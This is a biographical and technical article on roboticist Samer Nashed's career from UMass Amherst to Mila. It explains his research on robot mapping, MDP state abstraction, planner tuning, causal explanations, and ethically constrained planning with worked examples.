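# Samer B. Nashed: career and research from UMass Amherst to Mila

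## Education, advisers and posts, from Swarthmore to Montreal

Samer B. Nashed is a roboticist and computer scientist. He studies how robots map their surroundings, and how automated systems make decisions when computing time is short or when moral rules limit their actions. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) in 2023. That November he became a postdoctoral fellow in a robotics laboratory at the Université de Montréal with ties to Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He worked in three UMass laboratories between college and Montreal. His research topics changed with the laboratories, though not always on the official dates of his moves. He was writing about machine ethics with members of one group while he still formally belonged to another.

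### From physics to robot mapping

Nashed graduated from Swarthmore College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, in 2015 with a double major in physics and computer science. His first journal papers were in physics. According to his 2024 CV, he and five co-authors published a study of jamming, in which loosely packed particles lock into a solid, in *Physical Review Letters* in 2016, and a paper on measuring liquid crystals followed in 2017. Before either paper appeared, he had moved into robotics. He joined the Autonomous Mobile Robotics Laboratory at UMass under Joydeep Biswas in September 2015 and stayed until May 2019.

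Biswas works on mobile robots that must track their location over long deployments. He and Nashed wrote about maps that a robot maintains over the long term (2016) and about letting a person help a robot correct its map (2018). Both also belonged to the UMass Minutebots, which entered small wheeled robots in the RoboCup soccer competition in 2017 and 2018.

Much of this work, and of what Nashed did later, concerns simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out where it is on that map. The problem is like sketching a floor plan of an unfamiliar house in the dark. To draw the next doorway in the right place, the person sketching has to know where she is, but she can judge that only from the plan so far and a count of her steps. Each miscounted step distorts the plan a little. When she reaches a staircase she recognises, she learns how far the plan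 has drifted and can correct all of it, including her own position. Roboticists call this loop closure. If she mistakes a second staircase for the first, however, she will make a serious error and draw two different parts of the house as one. A robot has the same problem when it tracks its wheel rotations and senses its surroundings with a laser scanner or camera. In a short 2020 survey of loop closure detection, Nashed argued for rethinking how researchers evaluate it.

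He also did three industry internships. In the summer of 2017 he was a research intern at Nissan in Sunnyvale, California, where David Ilstrup mentored him. The two published a paper with Biswas in 2018 on how a self-driving car can tell which lane it is in, and they hold a 2021 US patent on vehicle localization. Nashed then did two applied scientist internships at Amazon, both mentored by Jong Jin Park. The first was at Amazon Robotics in North Reading, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2018, and the second was at Lab126, Amazon's device laboratory in Sunnyvale, from May to December 2019. He published a SLAM paper with Park and two others in 2021, and he shares a 2024 patent with Park and Joseph Durham.

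### Two advisers for one doctorate

Nashed received his master's degree in 2019. He lists Roderic Grupen as his adviser for it, although he had spent nearly four years in Biswas's laboratory and didn't formally join Grupen's until January 2020. He presumably changed advisers in 2019, around his months at Lab126.

Grupen heads the Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics at UMass and studies the connection between what a robot senses and how it moves. Nashed belonged to the laboratory until November 2023. Grupen advised his master's degree and jointly advised his doctorate, though he co-authored only two of the conference papers on Nashed's CV. The doctoral thesis is about robot mapping, specifically running several SLAM systems so that a robot can tolerate the failure of one.

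The other doctoral adviser was Shlomo Zilberstein, a professor of computer science who directs the Resource-Bounded Reasoning Laboratory. Zilberstein earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. According to UMass Amherst, he studies techniques that let complex systems make decisions despite uncertainty, missing information and limited computing resources, and his interests also include self-driving vehicles and safe and ethical AI. He has edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and in 2025 he won the Autonomous Agents Research Award of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. According to UMass Amherst's *Resource-Bounded Reasoning Research Group*, the systems also have to work in real time. A robot can't use a route that its planner finds too late, so the system also has to plan how long to spend thinking.

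Nashed lists himself as a member of Zilberstein's laboratory from January 2022 to November 2023, while he was also in Grupen's. Before he formally joined, he had written five papers with Zilberstein and Justin Svegliato, then a doctoral student in the laboratory. Two were short papers on moral autonomous systems published in 2020, and three were full conference papers published in 2021. One of the 2021 papers won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

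During his doctorate, Nashed also published a survey with Zilberstein in 2022 on opponent modeling, which means predicting what an adversary will do. In those years he also worked with Saaduddin Mahmud, Claudia Goldman and Zilberstein on methods for explaining an automated system's decisions by their causes, and he presented that research at a Berkeley workshop in June 2023. He was a teaching assistant for eight courses between 2018 and 2022, including the same artificial intelligence course four times.

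### Markov decision processes, policies and values

Nashed's papers with Zilberstein's group, like the group's other work, rely on the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

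A commuter with an old bicycle faces a small Markov decision process. Each morning the bicycle is either working or broken. If it works, she rides it, which is worth 2 points to her, and there is a 10% chance that it will be broken the next morning. If it is broken, she can either take the bus, which is worth 0 points and leaves the bicycle broken, or spend the morning on repairs, which is worth −3 points and gives her a working bicycle the next day. The word "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how often the bicycle has broken before.

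A policy specifies which action to take in each state. One policy for the commuter is to ride the bicycle when it works and take the bus when it is broken. Another is to ride it when it works and repair it when it is broken. Unlike a fixed plan for the week, a policy covers whatever state she finds the bicycle in.

To compare policies one needs the value function, which gives the total discounted reward that a policy is expected to collect from each state. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. If the policy is $\pi$, the value of a state $s$ is

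$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $R$ is the reward for today's action, $P$ is the probability of being in state $s'$ tomorrow, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. The value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state.

Suppose the commuter weights each day at 0.9 of the day before. Under the bus policy, a broken bicycle has a value of 0, since she will take the bus forever. A working one has a value $V$, where $V = 2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 10.5. Under the repair policy, the same calculation gives about 15.9 for a working bicycle and 11.3 for a broken one. On the morning of the breakdown the bus looks better by 3 points, but repairing is the better policy from either state. The value function gives a separate number for each state, so two policies can be equally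 good from one state and differ widely in value from another.

With two states, solving this takes a few lines of algebra. But a robot's state may combine its position, its battery charge, its load and the condition of every door on its route. Twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million states, and each further fact doubles the number. Finding an exact solution soon takes longer than the robot can wait. Nashed's papers on state abstraction address this problem by merging many detailed states into one. His ethics papers use the same model to restrict which policies a system may adopt.

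### Justin Svegliato and the joint papers

Svegliato studied computer science and philosophy at Marist College before his doctorate under Zilberstein. His philosophy background may help explain why Zilberstein's laboratory, which is devoted to efficient computation, produced papers on Kant. His dissertation was about metareasoning, which is deciding how to use computation, such as when to stop improving a plan and act on it. He defended it in October 2021 and the next month became a postdoctoral fellow at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He became a research scientist there in August 2023 and joined Microsoft as a senior research scientist in July 2024.

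He seems to have kept a connection with Berkeley. In September 2026, *Our People*, the staff list of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, still included him as a research scientist. This is weak evidence, since the same list describes a colleague's July 2018 move as upcoming. The list is more useful for its summary of his research, which is building autonomous systems that can operate in the open world for long periods efficiently, reliably and ethically.

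The collaboration with Nashed continued after the move to California. Nashed's 2024 CV lists 13 conference papers. Zilberstein co-wrote eight of them, and Svegliato co-wrote seven of those eight. The other one, written with Zilberstein and Grupen, is a 2024 paper on choosing between SLAM algorithms while a robot is running. Biswas co-wrote three others. Of the remaining two, one came out of the Amazon internships, and the other, which Nashed wrote alone, is about searching a robot's stored laser scans for similar ones.

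Russell co-authored three of the seven papers Nashed wrote with Svegliato, all three from 2022 or later, after Svegliato had gone to Berkeley. Nashed is first author of three of the seven and second author, after Svegliato, of the award-winning one. On the other three he is third, after a lead author from outside the original trio (Abhinav Bhatia, Mason Nakamura or Qingyuan Lu) and Svegliato.

### Montreal

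In July 2023 Nashed gave an invited talk on robust SLAM systems at the Montreal Robotics and Embodied AI Laboratory. Four months later he joined the lab as a postdoctoral fellow under Liam Paull.

Paull's background is close to the subject of Nashed's thesis. He is an associate professor at the Université de Montréal. Mila's *Liam Paull* lists a 2013 doctorate from the University of New Brunswick on planning for underwater vehicles, followed by postdoctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on SLAM for underwater robots. He stayed at MIT as a research scientist and led a Toyota-funded autonomous car project. He now works on the representations of the world that robots build, on modelling uncertainty, and on better ways to teach robots new tasks. He also co-founded and directs the Duckietown Foundation, which makes robotics teaching accessible to the public.

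The Robotics and Embodied AI Lab belongs to the university's department of computer science and operations research, known by its French initials DIRO. Its stated purpose is to make generalist robots, which can do many kinds of task. The lab is large for a university group. Paull's co-director Glen Berseth (2026) put it at over 30 members in a February job notice, *PostDoc Position in Foundational Models for Robotics*.

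Nashed has continued the mapping research there and has also worked on machine learning more generally. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether things that a robot saw earlier are still there or will come back. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, July 2026) examines whether image classifiers that learn new tasks one after another can still recognise an input that belongs to none of the tasks they have learned. The measure is how often a familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. In one test, a classifier learned five tasks in sequence and remained accurate on the first, but this measure fell by 35 percentage points for that task's images. Most of the loss came from a drift in the scale of the classifier's scores, and recalibrating them recovered most of it without any retraining.

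The same paper, by ElAraby and colleagues, is the latest evidence of where Nashed works. It lists his affiliation as DIRO and Mila at the Université de Montréal, so he was still there in July 2026, but it does not give job titles. His 2024 CV lists him as a postdoctoral fellow, and he may have held a different post at the university by the time the paper appeared.

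## Planning when computing time is short: work with Zilberstein's laboratory

Exact planning is slow on a large MDP because standard methods compute a value for every state and keep revising the values until they converge. State abstraction avoids much of this work by merging the original states, called ground states, into a smaller number of abstract states. The planner solves this smaller problem and applies the solution to the original MDP.

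But grouping states can hide details that matter. Suppose a warehouse robot's planner treats 100 floor cells as one abstract state, and one cell is the top of a stairwell, where a fall carries a 100-point penalty. If every cell has equal weight, the abstract state has an average penalty of 1 point. A shortcut across the area that saves 2 points then looks worthwhile, and the resulting policy doesn't steer the robot around the stairs.

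### Partial state abstractions

*Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions* (2021) presents a "partially abstract MDP", which keeps both levels of detail in one model by expanding a few chosen abstract states back into ground states and leaving the rest compressed. Nashed and Svegliato were equal first authors, and both of Nashed's doctoral advisers were among the other four authors.

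A problem with 1,000,000 ground states in groups of 100 has 10,000 abstract states. Expanding five groups replaces 5 abstract states with 500 ground states, so the model has 9,995 + 500 = 10,495 states, about 1% of the original number. The work can shrink by even more. If every state could lead to every other, one round of updates would cover a trillion pairs of states in the full problem and about 110 million in the partially abstract one.

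Within the expanded groups, the original rewards and probabilities apply. A compressed group $\bar s$ gets averages:

$$\bar R(\bar s,a)=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\psi(s)\,R(s,a) \qquad \bar T(\bar s,a,\bar s')=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\psi(s)\sum_{s'\in\bar s'}T(s,a,s')$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the transition probability (written $P$ in the earlier formula), and $\psi(s)$ is the probability that a robot somewhere in the group is in ground state $s$. The probability of moving from an expanded ground state into a compressed group is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each member of the group. The probability of moving from a group to an expanded ground state is an average over the group's members. The warehouse robot can therefore plan around the stairwell cell by cell while a battery charger three rooms away still influences its route.

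The system solves the fully abstract problem before it starts work, which gives it a crude policy for every ground state. The first time it enters a group, it expands that group, along with any others that an "expansion strategy" selects, and solves the new model. It then uses the solution to replace the crude policy for the group it is in. If the planner runs out of time, the system keeps using the crude policy. The method saves time only if the robot visits a small part of its world. A robot that entered all 10,000 groups would have to solve 10,000 problems of roughly 10,000 states each.

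Nashed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that photographs points of interest on Earth. At each step the satellite moves east and can turn its camera north or south, take a photo or do nothing. A photo's quality depends on the weather over the point, which changes at random. The 12 versions of the problem had between 288 and 110,592 ground states, and the abstract versions had between 8 and 768.

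They compared three expansion strategies. The naive strategy expands only the current group. The greedy one adds neighbouring groups that contain a point of interest, and the proactive one looks two groups away and also expands the area in between. On small problems the overhead outweighed the benefit, but on large ones the method cut planning time by several orders of magnitude, from hours to minutes. Some of the full problems were too large to solve, so their times are projections. In an example with 45,927 ground states, each partially abstract MDP took less than 1% of the time needed for the full problem.

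On average, the satellite collected nearly as much reward with the greedy and proactive strategies as with an optimal one. Results varied between trials, and Nashed and colleagues suspected that each strategy suited some layouts of the points better than others. The two largest problems had only ten trials each.

These experiments are better evidence for the method than its formal guarantee of a minimum value for the policy. The guarantee requires that, for any action, any two ground states in the same group differ by at most a threshold $\varepsilon$ in their rewards and in their probabilities of moving into any given group. An existing algorithm can then compute a range for the value of each state, and Nashed and colleagues sketch a proof that their policy never does worse than the bottom of that range.

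In the satellite problem, $\varepsilon$ has to be large because the satellite always moves into the next block from the eastern edge of a three-by-three block, but never from the middle. The guaranteed minimum is therefore probably far below the rewards in the experiments. Finer detail can make such bounds worse in MDPs, as Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* (2013). They had expected that it couldn't, as is the case in planning without chance events.

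The method also leaves the designer to choose the groups. Forghieri, Castel and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers rarely give explicit methods for building useful abstractions, and proposed one that starts with large regions and splits them step by step. Guarantees are still difficult to obtain across the field. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a large task into smaller ones, and in *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti judged that most kinds of MDP abstraction used for this are either too limited in what they can express or lack formal guarantees of efficiency.

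### Learning which abstraction to use

If the best expansion strategy depends on the layout, the system should choose its abstraction to suit each problem, and this choice is itself a metareasoning problem. *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (2022) uses deep reinforcement learning to make the choice, with a neural network that learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Nashed and Svegliato were again equal first authors, and their co-authors this time were Bhatia, Russell and Zilberstein.

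The network's inputs are summaries of where an MDP's rewards lie and how its states connect. These must be quick to compute, because choosing an abstraction uses up time that the abstraction is meant to save. The network's objective is "time-dependent utility", which rises with the quality of the policy and falls with the time taken to find it. On a standard benchmark domain, the learned selector beat several simple baselines and a strong heuristic, or rule of thumb. One domain is too few to tell how well it would do on problems with a different structure.

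### Tuning a planner while it runs

*Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, a 2022 paper led by Bhatia with Svegliato and other colleagues, applied the same kind of learning to anytime planners. These planners find a usable plan quickly and keep improving it until they are interrupted. Earlier metareasoning research focused mostly on when to stop such a planner. Bhatia and colleagues trained a network to decide that and also to adjust the planner's settings, or hyperparameters, during the run.

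In their main experiments the deadline was one second, and the utility of a plan of quality $q$ after $t$ seconds was

$$U(q,t)=q-(1.25^{t}-1)$$

Quality runs from 0 for no plan to 1 for an optimal one. A plan of quality 0.90 after half a second has a utility of about 0.78. If the planner continues to the deadline, quality rises to 0.95 but utility falls to 0.70, so it should have stopped sooner. The network's reward at each step is the change in utility since the previous step.

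One of the planners was anytime weighted A*, a search algorithm that explores partial routes in order of $g+w\,h$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. With a large weight $w$, the search moves more directly towards the goal and usually finds a mediocre plan early, while a smaller weight is slower at first but tends to give better plans in the end. At twenty points before the deadline, the network could raise or lower the weight, which had six possible values, or stop the search.

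The tests used 1,000 new instances of each of four problems: two sliding-tile puzzles, the travelling salesman problem and finding a path through a grid. When the network could adjust the weight but had to run to the deadline, it beat the best standard method on both puzzles and roughly matched it on the other two problems. When it could also stop early, it beat that method on all four. The first comparison is a fairer test of tuning, because in the second the standard planners still ran to the deadline and so always received the maximum time penalty of 0.25.

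A test with a robot motion planner gave clearer evidence, because time was not penalized and every method had the same limit of 1,000 samples. The planner, RRT*, grows a tree of possible paths by sampling points on a map. Average plan quality was about 0.73 when the network adjusted how far the tree grew at each step and where the samples fell, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for two fixed settings.

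Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein used the same approach in *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) to decide how far ahead a learning agent should simulate with its own model of the world. The method for tuning anytime planners was designed for search problems in which each move has only one possible outcome. In 2024, Matthew Budd and colleagues extended it to planning with MDPs in *Stop! Planner Time*.

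Both methods do all their planning before the first action. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, instead let the agent alternate between planning and acting. In one simulation, a robot crosses a radioactive area and is exposed to more radiation if it pauses to plan. Their controller learned to wait for a spot with little radiation before planning at length. They measured how much each method's total penalty exceeded that of an optimal policy that could plan without penalty, and the 2024 method's excess was 2.9 times theirs. Preventing the new controller from adjusting the planner's settings made almost no difference here, so the gain came from choosing where to plan. The same restriction made results 18% worse in their other test, a racetrack with a finish line that might be blocked. Tuning, the main addition in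 the 2022 paper, seems to matter much more in some problems than in others. Budd and colleagues' method also needs representative training problems and an accurate model of the environment.

Two other papers from 2023 cover related subjects. Mason Nakamura led one on contract programs, which build a robot's software from parts that each run within a time limit set in advance. Bhatia led the other, RL3, a workshop paper on meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn new tasks quickly.

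### Explaining why a policy chose an action

Nashed was first author of a survey of opponent modeling, which is about predicting agents' decisions. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, which he wrote as first author with Mahmud, Goldman and Zilberstein, is about explaining the decisions of a system whose MDP is known, since a policy specifies what to do but not why. The paper first appeared in 2022, and a short version followed at a conference in 2023.

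The basic test is to change one part of the problem and see whether the action changes. The commuter repairs her bicycle at a penalty of 3 points. If the penalty were 10, she would do better to take the bus permanently, so the low penalty is a cause of her choice.

To apply this test systematically, the four researchers represent the MDP as a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by equations that specify how each depends on others. They use two such models. The first covers the facts that make up a state, such as a robot's location. The researchers keep the policy fixed and use this model to find which action the policy would choose if a fact were different. The second covers rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states. It includes the equations that produce the policy, so changing a reward can change the policy.

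Sometimes changing one variable affects the action only if other variables change too. The definition of a cause therefore allows those other changes, provided that the original action returns when the suspected cause goes back to its actual value. An algorithm called MeanRESP gives each cause a "responsibility" score, which is higher when more of the cause's alternative values would change the action and when fewer other variables have to change with it.

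One example is a robot on a small grid that tracks its location, how soon it will break down and whether it is at a repair spot. In one case, it turned left when it was two steps from breaking down. The time to failure had the highest responsibility for this turn, 0.85 compared with 0.68 for location, because the robot would have broken down on the direct route to a nearby goal.

Another case revealed a badly designed reward. When each repair lost the robot 1 point, the rewards at two goals both helped cause a left turn. When each repair earned 2 points instead, one of those goals no longer mattered. The robot had no reason to go there, since it could collect points indefinitely by getting repaired.

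To find out whether people like such explanations, the researchers recruited 189 participants in the United States and Canada. Each watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations of what it did. Four came from the causal method and three from older heuristic methods, and all used the same sentence template. In one case, the heuristic explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

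For each kind of explanation that had both a causal and a heuristic version, participants preferred the causal one. However, they ranked the heuristic explanation based on facts about the state above the causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities. The study measured preference, so it does not show that causal explanations made people better at predicting the car's next move or spotting its mistakes.

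The method is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps, apart from some rounding of continuous quantities. For problems with no end point, it ignores influences beyond a chosen number of steps. Exact analysis needs a lot of computation when there are many variables, because the algorithm has to check combinations of them, so the researchers propose sampling for large problems. In 2023 Mahmud and Nashed were equal first authors of a follow-up workshop paper on estimating causal responsibility.

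## Ethical constraints on automated decisions: work with Justin Svegliato

A badly chosen reward can distort a robot's behaviour, as in the repair example. Developers who want a system to behave ethically still often adjust its reward, for example by adding a penalty for speeding to the reward for arriving early. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which won the AAAI award, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein argued against this practice. They proposed an ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS), which does its task as well as it can under a separate constraint taken from an ethical theory.

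### The case against putting ethics in the reward

They objected that in a complex model, a small change to the reward can cause large changes in behaviour that are hard to predict. They also objected that a single reward measures the task and the ethics on one scale, which sets how much danger to pedestrians each minute saved can justify, even if the developer never meant to decide that.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a short route worth 10 points or a safe route worth 7. The short route carries a 1% chance of something the developer wants to forbid, such as speeding past a school. With a penalty of 500 points, the short route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, so the vehicle takes the safe one. If the risk later falls to 0.1%, the short route is worth 9.5 and the vehicle takes it, even though the developer still wants to forbid speeding past the school. To keep the vehicle on the safe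 route, she would need a penalty above 3,000.

Some earlier robots had an "ethical governor", a module that permits or vetoes each action just before the robot takes it. Svegliato and colleagues objected that a governor is short-sighted. For example, it can permit a harmless turn onto a road where every later choice is bad. An ECAS instead applies its test to the whole policy.

### Task, ethical context and moral principle

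An ECAS has three parts. The decision-making model, here an MDP, covers only the task. The ethical context holds the information needed to judge behaviour, such as a list of duties and the seriousness of neglecting each one. The moral principle is a test that uses this information to mark each policy as moral or immoral. The system then looks for the best policy that passes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi)$$

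Here $\rho$ is the moral principle. If no policy satisfies it, the system is "unrealizable", and the developer has to reconsider the task or the ethics.

The same three researchers had demonstrated the idea in a two-page 2020 paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, with a simulated robot crossing a library. The robot had duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people, and it took a longer path to fulfil them, at a loss of 12.7 points, or 15.2%. The researchers call such a loss the price of morality, defined as the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy.

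The researchers use a linear program because there are too many policies to check one at a time. A problem with 20 states and 3 actions already has about 3.5 billion. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves it efficiently. The unknowns are "occupancy measures" $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted number of times that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$.

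The commuter with the old bicycle can serve as an example. If she starts with a working bicycle and repairs it whenever it breaks, she rides it about 9.17 discounted times and repairs it 0.83 times. At 2 points a ride and −3 a repair, that comes to 15.9, the value calculated earlier. The full program is

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a),\qquad \mu(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad c_\rho(\mu)$$

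where $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$. The equation keeps the counts consistent, because visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Everything up to this point is a standard way to solve an MDP. The addition is $c_\rho(\mu)$, the moral principle rewritten as a limit on the counts.

### Three ethical theories as constraints

According to divine command theory, an action is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The ECAS version takes a list of forbidden states and rejects any policy that could enter one. For each forbidden state $f$, the constraint is

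$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0$$

On the vehicle's short route, $T$ is 0.01, so the product is zero only if the vehicle never goes that way. It therefore takes the safe route, and the price of morality is 10 − 7 = 3. If the risk falls to 0.1%, the price of morality is still 3, because the test depends only on whether the probability is zero. On a real road, almost no action has exactly zero probability of harm, so a developer who wants the vehicle to move at all has to round small risks down to zero, which is itself a moral decision.

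The philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties recognises several basic duties that can conflict. The ECAS version gives each neglected duty a penalty and requires the expected total to stay within a tolerance. Suppose that speeding past the school has a penalty of 100 and the tolerance is 0.5. If the short route carries a 0.1% risk of speeding there, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the route is acceptable and the price of morality is zero. If the risk is 1%, the expected penalty is 1, which is too high. In that case, the linear program's solution is to pick one of the two routes at random, each half the time, which gives an expected penalty of exactly 0.5 and a value of 8.5.

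Many people would find it strange to fulfil a duty at a school crossing by tossing a coin. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) exclude random policies from their method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The penalties also bring back some of the arbitrariness that ECAS was meant to remove. A developer no longer has to weigh danger against time, but must still weigh one duty against another and choose the tolerance.

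Virtue ethics judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation. In the ECAS version, a "moral exemplar" supplies examples of good behaviour as sequences of states and actions, and the system may take an action in a state only if that pair appears in an example. The system can't work out what the exemplar would do in states the examples don't cover.

A philosopher would find all three versions simplistic. The published example for *morality*, the researchers' open-source library on npm, represents divine command theory as a list of three numbered squares on a grid. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may miss nuances of the theories and encourage others to write richer ones. Their driving experiments show that the limits themselves matter more than the theories' names.

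### Driving simulations and a user study

In the simulations, a self-driving car made three trips through a small city of streets, county roads and highways. On each road it met heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2 and light traffic otherwise. It could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy, which took the shortest route at high speed.

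| Theory | Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
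| Virtue ethics | Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The stricter divine command rule and the cautious version of virtue ethics reduce the car's performance by the same amount on every trip. The exemplar drives at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest driving that the divine command rule allows, so two opposed moral theories lead to the same driving. Adding highways and crowded places to what the exemplar avoids more than quadruples the performance loss on the second trip. The simulations confirm that the planner stays within the limits it is given, but they can't show that those limits are good or that they would hold in a city that differs from the model.

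The user study tested whether developers find the method easier. Seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but not ethics, each programmed the car twice in random order, once by changing the reward and once by filling in the ethical context for prima facie duties. The car was never to speed in heavy traffic, and it could commit lesser violations, such as speeding in light traffic, at most once per trip on average.

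With the ethical context, all seven produced a policy that met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. With the reward, most produced a car that was either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the ethical context and 45 with the reward.

The study had only seven participants, and its requirements suited one of the tools. "At most once on average" is already a tolerance on an expected total, so the experts could enter it almost directly as prima facie duties, whereas a reward has no natural way to express such a limit. The study is good evidence that a constraint is easier to get right than a reward when the requirement is itself a constraint. The successful policies also averaged exactly one violation, the maximum allowed, because an optimizer will use all of a moral tolerance if that saves time.

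### Who chooses the theory, and what if no policy passes?

An ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS) follows whatever moral principle its developers choose. Svegliato and colleagues say their method does not replace deliberation about that choice, and they warn developers against picking a theory because it is easy to program. They also want manufacturers to document the moral requirements. If a car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife, the owner's manual should state this. Where stakeholders disagree, the researchers suggest requiring a policy to satisfy several moral principles at once.

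This suggestion works only if some policy satisfies all the principles, and each added principle makes that less likely. Kolker and colleagues describe ECAS as maximizing expected reward under a single moral principle, and point out that it may find no moral solution. Their own method always returns a policy. It treats possible outcomes as arguments for or against a decision, and selects the policy least likely to lead to an outcome for which one could fairly blame the decision.

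Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, but Carla may die, or Hal may die anyway. An ECAS that forbids any chance of a death has no permissible policy here. Kolker and colleagues' procedure, which considers both the lives at stake and the duty not to steal, scores waiting at 0.84 and stealing at 1.0, where lower is better. It therefore selects waiting, despite Hal's low chance of survival.

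Nashed and his co-authors see it as an advantage that an ECAS can fail to find a policy, because the failure prompts developers to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. This argument is persuasive during development, but much less so when a robot is already in a situation where every option breaks a rule, because the least bad policy is then more useful than none.

### Moral communities

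Every moral rule for a machine also determines which agents' interests count. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein call these agents the moral community. A duty to stay in lane protects the driver and other motorists, but by itself it may neglect cyclists and road workers, and nothing in the program shows that they were left out.

They classify systems by how much of the community the ethical context describes. An inclusive ECAS has a model of every member, which describes the states that member can be in and how good each state is for them. A selective ECAS has models of only some members. An exclusive ECAS has none, and its community is implicit in its duties or forbidden states. Explicit models make it harder to forget someone, but they require more engineering work and more computation.

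With such models, the researchers could write three further moral principles:

- The veil of ignorance, from the philosopher John Rawls, requires an agent to decide as if it didn't know its own circumstances. The ECAS version hides certain facts, such as which lane a car is in. The car's value must then be within a tolerance of the value for any other car whose situation is otherwise the same.
- The Golden Rule becomes a limit on harm. No action may lower the expected value of any other member by more than the tolerance.
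- Act utilitarianism requires an action whose total expected value for the members is within the tolerance of the highest possible total.

Suppose driving on would leave one motorist 2 points worse off and another 3 points better off, while stopping would change nothing for either. With a tolerance of 1, the Golden Rule forbids driving on because the first motorist would lose more than that. Act utilitarianism with no tolerance requires driving on because the total would rise by 1. Both theories are again simplified. The Golden Rule is usually about how one would wish to be treated, which the formula does not represent.

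Applying the last two principles requires predicting how each action affects every member, which takes a lot of computation. For a car with 100 states and two actions, and four other cars with 100 states each, the worst-case formula for the Golden Rule gives about 2.4 billion operations. The veil of ignorance with one hidden fact needs about 120,000, because it compares values without predicting effects. In practice, most transitions are impossible and the program can skip them. Nashed and colleagues generated policies for problems of roughly this size in under a second.

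They compared the principles on a simulated road where two lanes merge into one. A car with the right of way can continue or let another car in, and it loses a point for every step until it gets through the merge. Without a moral principle, it always continues.

Act utilitarianism produced the widest range of behaviour. The car always gave way at tolerances below 1.8, gave way in some states between 1.8 and 3.8, and never gave way above 3.8. Act utilitarianism also always had a solution, since some action must have the highest total, but it doesn't limit the harm to any one member. Under the Golden Rule, the car gave way in some states at tolerances below 0.48 and never above that. When the researchers added a risk of accidents, no policy satisfied the rule at tolerances below 0.5, and the car could always continue above 0.5. The veil of ignorance was similarly all-or-nothing, at least for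 policies without random choices. With the lane hidden, no policy satisfied it at tolerances below 1.69.

The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the choice of ethical theory, and none of the philosophers behind the theories specified a value for it. The effect of changing it is also hard to predict. Under act utilitarianism, raising the tolerance sometimes changed the policy without lowering the price of morality.

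Another of their tests bears on the most serious objection to ECAS, that its guarantee holds only if the model is right. They replaced the predictions of how the car's actions affect other cars with uniform guesses. The car then never gave way under either act utilitarianism or the Golden Rule, even at a tolerance of zero. The policy still satisfied the moral principle, but the principle no longer affected the car's behaviour.

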